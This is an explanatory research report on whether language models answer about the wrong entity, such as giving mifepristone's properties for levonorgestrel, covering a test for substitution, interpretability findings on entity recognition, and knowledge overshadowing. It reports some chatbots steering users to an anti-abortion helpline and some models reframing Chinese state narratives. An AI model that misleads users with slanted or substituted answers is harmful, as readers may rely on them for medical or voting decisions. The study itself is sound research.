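# Do language models answer about the wrong contested drug, policy or person?

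## What counts as swapping one entity for another?

Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give a wrong answer that would have been right if the question had been about something else. For example, a model asked about one drug might give the dosage of another, or a model asked about a senator might give a different senator's voting record. Such a mix-up can be especially harmful when it involves a *contested entity*, which is a named thing (a drug, a law, an organisation, an office or a person) that political camps publicly disagree about. Readers may rely on the mistake when they vote or make a medical decision.

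Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next word (or, more precisely, the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of words, the weights hold a great deal of factual information, but not in separate entries that an engineer could look up and correct. The link between a drug's name and its effects depends on many weights, which the model also uses for other names that appear in similar sentences. Training stops at a cut-off date, and the weights contain nothing about what happened afterwards.

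Many chatbots can now search the web. In *retrieval*, software fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights don't change, so it answers from both its memory and the documents. These may disagree, and either can lead to the wrong entity. A retrieved page may be about a namesake. *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of test questions with misleading passages, pairs a question about the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, with a passage about the Adams Township in Coshocton County. The model's memory may also be out of date. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a system that weighed a model's memory against a database of facts sometimes used the outdated memory even though the database was current.

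### The two-part test

An answer contains an *entity substitution* when it makes a claim that is false of the asked-about entity (whatever the question names or describes) but true of a different, identifiable entity, called the *substitute*. A false claim that is true of no identifiable entity is an ordinary mistake. The cause of the error does not matter. A model makes a substitution whether it copies a figure from the wrong township's page or produces the same figure from its weights.

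In this report, swapping one entity for another always means an error in an answer. The research literature also uses the phrase for an experimental method. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaces a name in a passage with another name to see whether the model follows the passage or its memory.

Here is an invented example, built on real drug facts. Someone asks a chatbot how levonorgestrel works and how late one can take it. Levonorgestrel is the emergency contraceptive sold in the United States as Plan B One-Step. The likely substitute is mifepristone, the abortion pill. The US drug regulator describes the first in the FDA's *Plan B One-Step (1.5 mg levonorgestrel) Information* and the second in the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy*, and the two have little in common:

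| | Levonorgestrel | Mifepristone |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stops or delays the release of an egg | Blocks progesterone, a hormone a pregnancy needs to continue |
| Existing pregnancy | No effect | Ends it, when used with a second drug, misoprostol |
| Time limit | Within 72 hours of sex | Through ten weeks of pregnancy |
| Dose | One 1.5 mg tablet | 200 mg, then 800 micrograms of misoprostol a day or two later |

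In a *name swap*, the answer names the substitute. Asked about levonorgestrel, the chatbot might reply that the pill in question is mifepristone, which blocks progesterone and works through ten weeks of pregnancy. Both facts are true of mifepristone, but the question was about levonorgestrel, so the claim to check is the implied one, that levonorgestrel blocks progesterone. A reader who notices the unfamiliar name may catch the error.

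In a *property transfer*, the answer has the right name but the substitute's properties. An example is the false claim that levonorgestrel blocks progesterone and can end a pregnancy of up to ten weeks, which is true of mifepristone. Because the name is correct, the error is hard to notice. Someone who is already pregnant might take levonorgestrel to end the pregnancy, which it won't do, and someone who objects to abortion might turn down a contraceptive.

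How firmly one can identify the substitute depends on how specific the answer is. "It ends an early pregnancy" fits misoprostol as well as mifepristone. Add the progesterone and the 200 mg, and only mifepristone is left. (How to turn that into a scoring rule is a separate problem.)

People often make this transfer. A poll by KFF (2023), a US health-policy organisation, found that 62% knew emergency contraceptive pills were not the same as the abortion pill. Yet 73% of those who had heard of emergency contraceptives wrongly thought they could end a pregnancy in its early stages. Taken together, the figures mean that about three in ten people or more knew the pills were different but still held this false belief. The 19th (2023), a news site, linked some of the confusion to efforts by some politicians and anti-abortion groups to equate the two drugs. A model trained on what people write could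 therefore repeat a mix-up already in its training text. That would still count as a substitution under the two-part test, though it has a different cause from a confusion that arises inside the model.

### Errors that look like substitutions

The error closest to substitution is pure invention, where a model describes someone who doesn't exist. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu report putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. No actual Japanese scientist seems to fit that description, so we count the answer as invention. If someone found a scientist who did fit, it would count as substitution, so the classification depends partly on how hard the checker looks.

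Published rates of entity errors don't measure substitution, because existing classifications of model errors group them differently. *HAD* (2025) classes confusion between individuals as faulty inference, separate from fabrication. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has an "entity-error" category, with the example of Thomas Edison inventing the telephone. As a reply to a question about Edison, that would be a property transfer from Alexander Graham Bell. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, instead applies the label "entity error" to replies that replace the correct entity with an entirely unrelated one, whether or not the rest of the answer is true of the substituted entity.

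An answer about the wrong entity counts as a swap when the question makes clear which entity it means. If the question is ambiguous, the model can't clearly be blamed. "Boeing", for example, is both a company and the man who founded it. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models, all long since superseded, on 49 such names. When the question only hinted at the meaning, for instance by asking for a date of birth, the models chose the intended meaning 85.4% of the time if it was the one they favoured by default and 74.5% of the time if it was not. These errors are not clearly swaps. But even when the question stated the meaning ("a person Boeing"), the models still went wrong about 15% of the time on the less favoured meanings, with one replying that Boeing is not a person but a corporation.

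An outdated answer also counts as a swap only if it involves a second entity. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 for use through seven weeks of pregnancy and extended that to ten weeks in 2016. A model that answers "seven weeks" today is giving an old fact about the right drug, which is not a substitution. A model that names the previous governor when asked who the governor is has named a different person, which counts as a swap over time. Plan B is a subtler case. The original product, which is no longer on the market, came as two 0.75 mg tablets taken twelve hours apart, and Plan B One-Step replaced it with a single tablet. Giving two-dose instructions in reply to a question about Plan B One-Step is a property transfer, because it attributes the older product's dosing to the newer one.

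The governor question needs an extra condition because it describes a person without naming one, so any wrong name would be trivially "true of somebody else". A wrong answer to this kind of question counts as a substitution only if it correctly answers a closely related question, such as who held the office last year or who holds it in the next state.

Describing the right entity in a slanted way is a different failure from swapping it for another, and on contested subjects it is much better documented. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 responses from nine models that handle both images and text, and scored whether each response advanced the Chinese government's official account. A model that calls the detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" is still talking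 about those facilities. Yang and colleagues also use the term "substitution", but for one of the rhetorical strategies they catalogue. Loaded vocabulary is another form of slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests models with the rival labels "Russia's unprovoked invasion" and "Russia's special military operation", which refer to the same war.

Chatbots can also give bad medical advice without confusing one drug with another. When Campaign for Accountability (2025), an advocacy group, asked five chatbots about options after taking mifepristone, all five answered at least one of two queries by pointing to an "abortion pill reversal" helpline run by an anti-abortion organisation. *Automating untruths*, an early test of ChatGPT, found that it described how to use abortion pills mostly accurately but often overstated the risks.

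The remaining case is deflection, where the answer moves to a safer topic. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes outright refusal ("hard" censorship) from evasive replies ("soft" censorship). Pan and Xu give an example of evasion in which a model asked about internet censorship in China left out the Great Firewall and talked about the government managing the internet in accordance with the law. A deflection can come close to a name swap. A chatbot asked about mifepristone makes a substitution if it presents facts about a contraceptive as the answer, but not if it openly changes the subject by offering to discuss contraception instead.

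Misspelled names are a borderline case because the right answer depends on whom the user meant. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three recent models received slightly altered names of public figures and matched them to the real figure between 66.0% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time. This match is what the user wanted if they made a typing error, but it counts as a substitution if the name as typed belongs to a real but obscure person.

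Choosing one rival claimant over another mostly doesn't count as a swap. *Same question, different history* (2026) covers 75,896 answers to questions where several parties compete for credit. The language of the question affected which claim the models brought forward. But when the credit is in dispute, nobody can establish that the answer is false of the entity in the question, so the two-part test can't be applied.

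### What "systematically" requires

A screenshot of one swap shows that swaps happen. To be called systematic, they should occur more often than chance, recur when someone repeats the test, and preferably run in one direction.

A false claim about one drug will sometimes be true of another by accident, so we need a baseline for how often this happens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model makes 50 false claims about levonorgestrel, each true of exactly one of ten comparable drugs. If the errors were spread evenly, about five would be true of each drug, and 30 that were true of mifepristone would be far too many for accident. But an even spread is a crude assumption, because some drugs resemble levonorgestrel more than others do. A better baseline comes from a *matched control pair*, two uncontested entities that are as similar to each other, and as common in the training data, as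 the contested pair.

An existing procedure can test whether an error is repeatable. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take a question that a model got wrong and reword it several ways without adding information. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings.

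The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where the standard example is an entity swap. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If a model's swap disappears when the question is reworded, this suggests that the model can retrieve the right fact but a wrong one displaced it on that occasion. A swap that persists across all ten wordings suggests that the model lacks the right fact or can't retrieve it. Either kind of swap could be systematic. One that appears in four wordings out of ten is still a pattern if it keeps appearing at that rate and always produces the same substitute.

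Comparing two rates shows the direction of substitution. The *substitution rate* r(A→B) is the share of answers about A that contain a claim false of A and true of B, and r(B→A) is the reverse. If the rates are roughly equal, the two entities are simply easy to confuse. If r(A→B) is much larger, answers are biased toward B, and the obvious explanation is that B is more common in the training data. Bias toward the more common entity is usually called *knowledge overshadowing*.

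### Frequency and political salience

*Frequency* is how often an entity appears in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so researchers estimate frequency from Wikipedia or public text collections. Sedova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views. *Political salience* is how much an entity features in political dispute. An everyday painkiller can be very frequent but barely salient, while a local ballot measure can be highly salient but rare in the data.

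The two drugs show how frequency and salience can differ. In early 2023, KFF found that 93% of US adults had heard of emergency contraceptive pills and only 31% of mifepristone. Yet mifepristone was at the centre of the political fight, and it still is. In the poll by KFF (2026), 52% of Republicans supported a nationwide ban on it and 81% of Democrats opposed one. The FDA is reviewing the drug's safety and will not finish before 2027, according to CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year*. Public familiarity is only a rough guide to frequency in text, but if it holds here, the two explanations predict opposite errors. A pull toward the more frequent entity would put facts about emergency contraceptive pills into answers about mifepristone, while a pull toward the more salient one would do the reverse, as in the invented example.

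Contested entities tend to be written about more, because disputes generate text. By the middle of 2026, the share of adults who had heard of mifepristone had risen to 60%, and KFF connects the rise with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* and the lawsuits that followed. A higher rate of swaps among contested entities could therefore result from the dispute itself or from the extra text about them.

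As of December 2026, a search of the research literature finds no published experiment that asks models about contested entities, counts the answers that are true of a substitute, and compares the count with that for uncontested pairs. The usual ways of grading answers would also hide such swaps. Kim and colleagues examined papers on false output from five major conferences and found that most report a single overall error rate. An audit of health chatbots described by BMJ (2026) sorted replies by how problematic they were. The study closest to the example above is *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer, 2026), which gave three AI systems ten fictitious cases, with emergency contraception among the topics, and had two gynaecologists judge the replies for accuracy and comprehensiveness. A reply that described mifepristone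 under levonorgestrel's name would have lost marks for accuracy, but the score would not have shown why.

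## How does a model tell similar entities apart internally?

Each time a name appears in a question, a language model builds a temporary description of what the name refers to. This description is a *vector*, a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and the model's answer depends on it. If two entities have nearly the same vector, the model is likely to give nearly the same answers about both.

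### From a name to an answer

The model splits the question into tokens and turns each one into a vector. A stack of *layers*, often several dozen, then updates the vectors, one layer after another. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that works on each vector separately. The last token's final vector determines the first word of the answer.

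A model first has to put the name together. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this step in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Early attention heads merge the parts of a name into the vector of its last token, so the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" comes to represent the basketball player. This step can go wrong when two names share parts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes teaching a model invented facts about invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The more the new names overlapped with real ones inside the model, the more the model forgot. The content of the new facts made little difference.

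Next, the model adds facts to the name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates the vectors inside Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, into words. The names Tesla, Curie and Newton produced alternating current, radioactivity and gravity. The invented name Halvard Kessler produced only fragments of names. A real but obscure entity presumably falls in between, with a few correct associations and many gaps.

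Finally, later attention heads select the requested fact and copy it to the end of the question, where the answer begins. This step can fail even if the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can pick the right answer in a multiple-choice question when they can't produce it unaided, and that reasoning before answering helps them recover it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, substituted one entity for another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it internally went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the components representing Texas and activated those representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still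 mentioned Dallas. The later steps had worked normally, but on the wrong state.

### Measuring how far entities overlap

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well five open models keep entities apart: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took about 160,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities and recorded the vector at the last token of each mention. Because models process text from left to right, they entered each sentence twice and used the second copy, so that the model had already processed the whole sentence when it reached the name. They compressed each vector to 20 numbers, then averaged each entity's vectors to find its centre. An entity's *cluster* is all the vectors closer to its centre than to any other entity's.

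If the model separates entities perfectly, each cluster contains all the mentions of one entity and nothing else. *Purity* measures whether a cluster is free of other entities, and *inverse purity* measures whether an entity's mentions stay in its own cluster:

- Purity of a cluster = mentions of the most common entity in the cluster ÷ all mentions in the cluster
- Inverse purity of an entity = mentions of the entity in its own cluster ÷ all mentions of the entity
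- F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity ÷ (purity + inverse purity)

The overall purity and inverse purity are averages weighted by size, and F1 combines them into one score from 0 to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers, using ten mentions each of levonorgestrel (the emergency contraceptive) and mifepristone (the abortion pill):

| | In levonorgestrel's cluster | In mifepristone's cluster |
|---|---|---|
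| Mentions of levonorgestrel | 6 | 4 |
| Mentions of mifepristone | 1 | 9 |

The purity of levonorgestrel's cluster is 6/7, or 0.86, and that of mifepristone's is 9/13, or 0.69. The overall purity is (6 + 9)/20 = 0.75. Inverse purity is 6/10 for levonorgestrel and 9/10 for mifepristone, which also gives 0.75 overall, so F1 is 0.75. (The two overall figures differ only when a cluster contains more mentions of another entity than of its own.) F1 does not show the direction of the confusion, which here was mostly one way, with four mentions of levonorgestrel in mifepristone's cluster and only one of mifepristone in levonorgestrel's.

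Sakata and colleagues calculated F1 for names of increasing difficulty and summarised the results as an area under the curve, which is close to an average F1. For ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city or the university, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. FastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.35. For entities with several different names, GPT-2 scored 0.66, barely above FastText's 0.61, and the other models scored up to about 0.8. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because one groups the data by name and the other by entity. Both may also overstate how well the models separate entities, since the compression method uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate them.

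Models rely largely on context to tell similar entities apart. When Llama 2 7B starts processing a sentence, its vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, but they are clearly separate by the eighth of its 32 layers. A question that contains little besides the name gives the model less context for identifying which entity is meant.

Entities with several names may be the greater worry for contested subjects. Mifepristone is also called Mifeprex and RU-486, and many laws have both an official title and a nickname. Sakata and colleagues tested whether the choice of name affects answers by asking Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using different names for each organisation. The most common answer came up 71% of the time on average for 20 organisations that each had similar names, but only 39% of the time for 20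 that each had very different names. The inconsistent answers were often wrong but close. For example, the model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 and the "Red Crescent" to 1919.

They also ran a test close to one for swaps, inserting an entity's vector into a question that asked which of two entities it referred to. The wrong option was the entity's nearest neighbour inside the model (San Francisco for San Diego, Nissan for Tesla). Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time at best, against 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the procedure itself, because transplanting a vector into an unrelated question is artificial. The model did only slightly better on entities with better-separated vectors (a correlation of 0.18), so overlap between vectors is a poor guide to which entities a model will mix up.

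The method also misses any confusion with an entity outside the data. For example, it can detect a mix-up between Barack and Michelle Obama only if the sentences mention both. The researchers left out entities with fewer than five mentions, probably including many of the obscure ones most at risk of being confused.

### How a familiar name turns off caution

A model that can't identify what a name refers to could decline to answer. Whether it does depends partly on a separate signal for how familiar the name is.

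Ferrando and colleagues found this signal with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a vector into thousands of components called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They counted an entity as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

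Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a weaker effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, so it can keep facts from reaching the answer as well as trigger a refusal. The results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

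Lindsey and colleagues worked out more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, features representing "can't answer" are active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, known-entity features suppress them and the model replies "Basketball". When someone asks about Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them, and the model replies with an apology that it has no record of such a person.

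The same circuit can also produce wrong answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model refused instead. This is a property transfer under the two-part test because the claim is false of Karpathy and true of three other people. Researchers have rarely traced a naturally occurring substitution like this inside a model.

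Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features should also have made the model refuse the Michael Jordan question if the simple account were right, but it didn't.

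### What happens when a name is only half-recognised

The Karpathy case suggests that, in general, a name may be familiar enough to turn off the model's caution without leading the model to recall the fact the question asks for. The model then gives whatever answer best fits the other information it has, which may be a fact about a similar entity. A junior senator or a state ballot measure could easily have such a half-familiar name.

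There is good evidence that a model can recognise a name without knowing much about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, on famous, obscure and invented names. The internal activity of even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet out of 42 famous athletes, the four models, from smallest to largest, gave consistently correct answers about 0, 2, 10 and 19, or 6, 16, 24 and 33 by a more lenient standard. Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals.

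Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that the familiarity score rose with an entity's Wikipedia page views in models adapted to Polish, but hardly at all in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Of the twelve models, only Gemma 4 12B refused questions without intervention. Shifting its vectors toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them toward "familiar" cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

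This supports the first half of the prediction, that a familiar name can lead to a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't show the second half, that the wrong answer will be true of another entity. The small Bielik models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. *What's in a Name?* (2026) offers better evidence for the second half. It found that models which accepted a fictitious drug as real often gave it a real drug's properties.

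Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects, for which the right response was to refuse. The models were more likely to make up an answer when a single simple formula could convert a subject's vector into the answer's vector. Such a formula gives an answer for any vector, even if the model has no facts about the subject. If this carries over to real entities, a model could refuse one question about a half-familiar drug and confidently answer another question about the same drug incorrectly.

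A model can also answer when it should abstain for reasons unrelated to names. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on unanswerable questions, such as reading questions whose answer was missing from the passage. Components in the earlier layers pushed toward answering, and later components that pushed toward abstaining were often too weak to overcome them. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. So when a model answers about the wrong entity, that doesn't prove it treated the name in the question as familiar.

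In *When the Text Is Silent*, recent commercial models still claimed to recognise between 5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 20% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of invented names. But they rarely gave a person facts that belonged to someone with a similar name. In one test, the models read a short text about a person and were asked for an occupation that the text didn't mention. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a celebrity's occupation 17% of the time when the person had the celebrity's exact name, and about 1% of the time when the name was one letter off. The other two models never gave the celebrity's occupation. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the models were told to rely only on the text, whereas an ordinary user wants them to use outside knowledge.

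### Contested entities and larger models

None of these studies of model internals set out to test contested entities. Ferrando and colleagues used players, films, cities and songs, and Brzezinka used athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Sakata and colleagues illustrate their method with Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and their sentences probably mention many other politicians, but they don't report separate results for politicians. *When the Text Is Silent* includes 123 political figures but examines only the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations from memory more often for politicians than for the average celebrity (23.6 versus 17.0 percentage points above the rate for invented names), but the figure for musicians was higher, at 26.5, so political dispute is not an obvious explanation.

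Most of this work also uses small models, because researchers need a model's weights to study its internals and the leading companies don't release theirs. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic studied itself, but it dates from 2024. The error rates of small models are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. Bielik's results improved steeply with size, and a much larger model would presumably get nearly all the famous athletes right. The gap between familiarity and knowledge may still exist in larger models, but for more obscure names.

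Even among small models, some have internal states that are more useful than others for predicting whether an answer will be correct. Kazei (2026) tested this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. For Llama 3.2 3B, the predictions worked across several sets of questions. For Qwen3 1.7B, using the internal state improved predictions on Kazei's main test by about three percentage points or less over using only features of the question, such as its topic and the year it mentioned. A study that skips this comparison may attribute a signal to the model's internal state when it comes from the wording of the question. The same problem would arise with contested entities, since questions about abortion drugs are worded differently from questions about painkillers.

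## Do wrong answers drift toward better-known entities?

If a model can't recall the fact a question asks for, it may instead give one that appeared more often in its training data. Researchers have tested this by training models on data in which one fact is much more common than another, and by checking whether the wrong answers of existing models are unusually well known. The training experiments show a clear effect of frequency. The evidence from existing models is mixed, and some of it is weaker than it looks.

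### Knowledge overshadowing

In knowledge overshadowing, two facts share most of their wording and the more frequent one displaces the rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, first showed it in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model's list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The training text had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. Both names correctly answer a closely related question (who are some outstanding AI scientists?), so this counts as a substitution under the two-part test.

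Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, made the idea measurable by splitting each question into *shared wording*, which appears with both facts, and *distinguishing tokens*, which appear with only one. In "How does the pill levonorgestrel work?", the drug's name is the distinguishing part, and the rest could equally be asked about mifepristone. Suppose the training data explains mifepristone more often. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers as if the question contained only the shared wording, and states that levonorgestrel blocks progesterone, as mifepristone does.

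They measure this with three quantities:

- RR (recall rate) = how often the model gives the common answer to the common question
- HR (hallucination rate) = how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question
- R (relative hallucination rate) = HR ÷ RR

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "blocks progesterone" appears in 90% of a model's answers about mifepristone and 18% of its answers about levonorgestrel. Then R = 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. If the phrase appeared in only 20% of the mifepristone answers, R would be 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. The error appears in 18% of levonorgestrel answers in both cases, but in the second the model hardly distinguishes between the two names.

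Zhang and colleagues stress that a model can replace even a well-covered fact with one that has more coverage, because the risk depends on the ratio of their coverage. This matters for contested entities, which are often heavily covered.

### How the effect grows with frequency

Zhang and colleagues write P for the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number of the rare one. Their law is

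R(P) = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>)

where α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants that they fit to the data. Multiplying P by ten always adds the same amount to R, whether the ratio goes from 2:1 to 20:1 or from 10:1 to 100:1. P<sub>c</sub> is the ratio at which R falls to zero.

The 2024 paper has figures that one can try this on. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B extra training on invented events, then asked when the events had happened. The middle column shows how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to its recall of the common one. The last column is a straight line (on a log scale) drawn through the first and last measurements:

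| Ratio of common to rare | Measured R | Line through the end points |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 25:1 | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| 50:1 | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| 100:1 | 70.5% | 70.5% |

With logarithms to base 10, α is 24.8 percentage points and P<sub>c</sub> is about 0.14. The line is roughly right, but it misses the middle measurements by four or five points. It also can't hold everywhere, because it would give an R of 21% for two equally common facts and more than 100% once the ratio passed about 1,500:1, which real pairs of entities could easily exceed.

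The main evidence for the law comes from the 2025 paper. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, using six ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 and keeping everything else constant. R rose with the logarithm of the ratio. It also rose when the shared wording was longer relative to the distinguishing tokens, so a model should be more likely to overlook a single drug name in a long question than in a short one. The law fitted to random tokens then predicted error rates for models trained further on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%, or about four percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

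Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is good evidence that an imbalance in frequency alone can cause substitutions. All the training statements were true, so the model didn't copy the errors from its data. But random tokens have no meaning, and the model saw each distinguishing token only in the few examples that contained it. A real drug name also appears in sentences about side effects, prices and court cases, which help the model distinguish it from other drugs. The experiment used at most about 20 million tokens, whereas a commercial model trains on trillions.

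Zhang and colleagues have only individual examples for commercial models. In one clear case of property transfer, they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, an author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The correct answer was Yi Tay.

They also propose a remedy called *CoDA* (contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge). It removes words from the question one at a time and checks whether the model's prediction changes. If removing "levonorgestrel" makes hardly any difference, the model was ignoring the name. CoDA then scores each possible next token by

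log p(token | full question) − log p(token | question without the name)

which favours answers that depend on the name. "Blocks progesterone" gets a score near zero if it was about as likely without the name, while an answer that the name makes more likely gets a positive score. The best gains were 27.9 percentage points on a test of overshadowing, 18.3 on a test where a passage contradicts the model's memory and 13.1 on a test with altered proverbs. Even so, the two 7-billion-parameter models still got more than half of the synthetic overshadowing questions wrong. CoDA also needs the model's probabilities for each token, which most commercial services don't provide.

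### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models overshadow more, and suggest that this is because they compress and generalise more strongly. If this were true of current models, substitutions would get worse as models grew. The researchers' own figures only weakly support the trend. In the 2024 experiment with random tokens, they tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The average rate over four ratios was 77.3% for the smallest (160 million parameters), between 78.4% and 78.7% for the next three, and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

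On ordinary tests of rare facts, however, larger models do better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge, cites earlier work in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

 

The gap between common and rare facts has also shifted from storage toward recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. So a large model usually has the rare fact but sometimes fails to recall it, as one would expect if a more common fact were interfering. But the grading didn't record whether wrong answers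 were true of something better known, so these results can't show how often that happened.

### Are wrong answers unusually popular?

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured the popularity of each director, performer or city by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it, and compared each wrong answer with the right one. For ChatGPT, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the subject.

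| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers more popular than the right one (five open models) | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

These percentages mean little without knowing what chance would give. Suppose that a model with no preference for fame picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to the other questions. If it failed equally often on all questions, about half of its wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones. But models fail more often when the right answer is obscure. The median popularity of the right performer was 64 when ChatGPT got the song right and 31.5 when it got it wrong. A random performer would be more popular than these obscure ones more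 than half of the time. The shares for films and songs are therefore about what one might see without any drift toward fame. (Picking at random from all the world's directors, most of whom are obscure, would give a much lower figure. Ni and colleagues don't report a baseline of either kind.)

The basketball results are harder to put down to chance. ChatGPT's wrong cities were far more popular than the right ones, and it repeated them so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. However, a big city is also the best guess for someone who doesn't know where a player was born, since more players come from big cities. These answers also aren't substitutions under the two-part test, because "born in Chicago" is true of too many players to identify any one of them as the substitute.

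ChatGPT's wrong film answers were instead less popular than the right directors, with a median popularity of 5 against 21. One possible reason is that it got 94% of the films right, so its 828 analysed errors come from an unusual remainder. Another is that invented or misspelled names may have pulled the median down. In a later part of the study, Ni and colleagues gave names they couldn't find in the database a popularity of zero, and they may have done the same here. Either way, the best-informed model showed no drift toward better-known names on the subject it knew best, which fits Ni and colleagues' finding that the drift is strongest where models know least.

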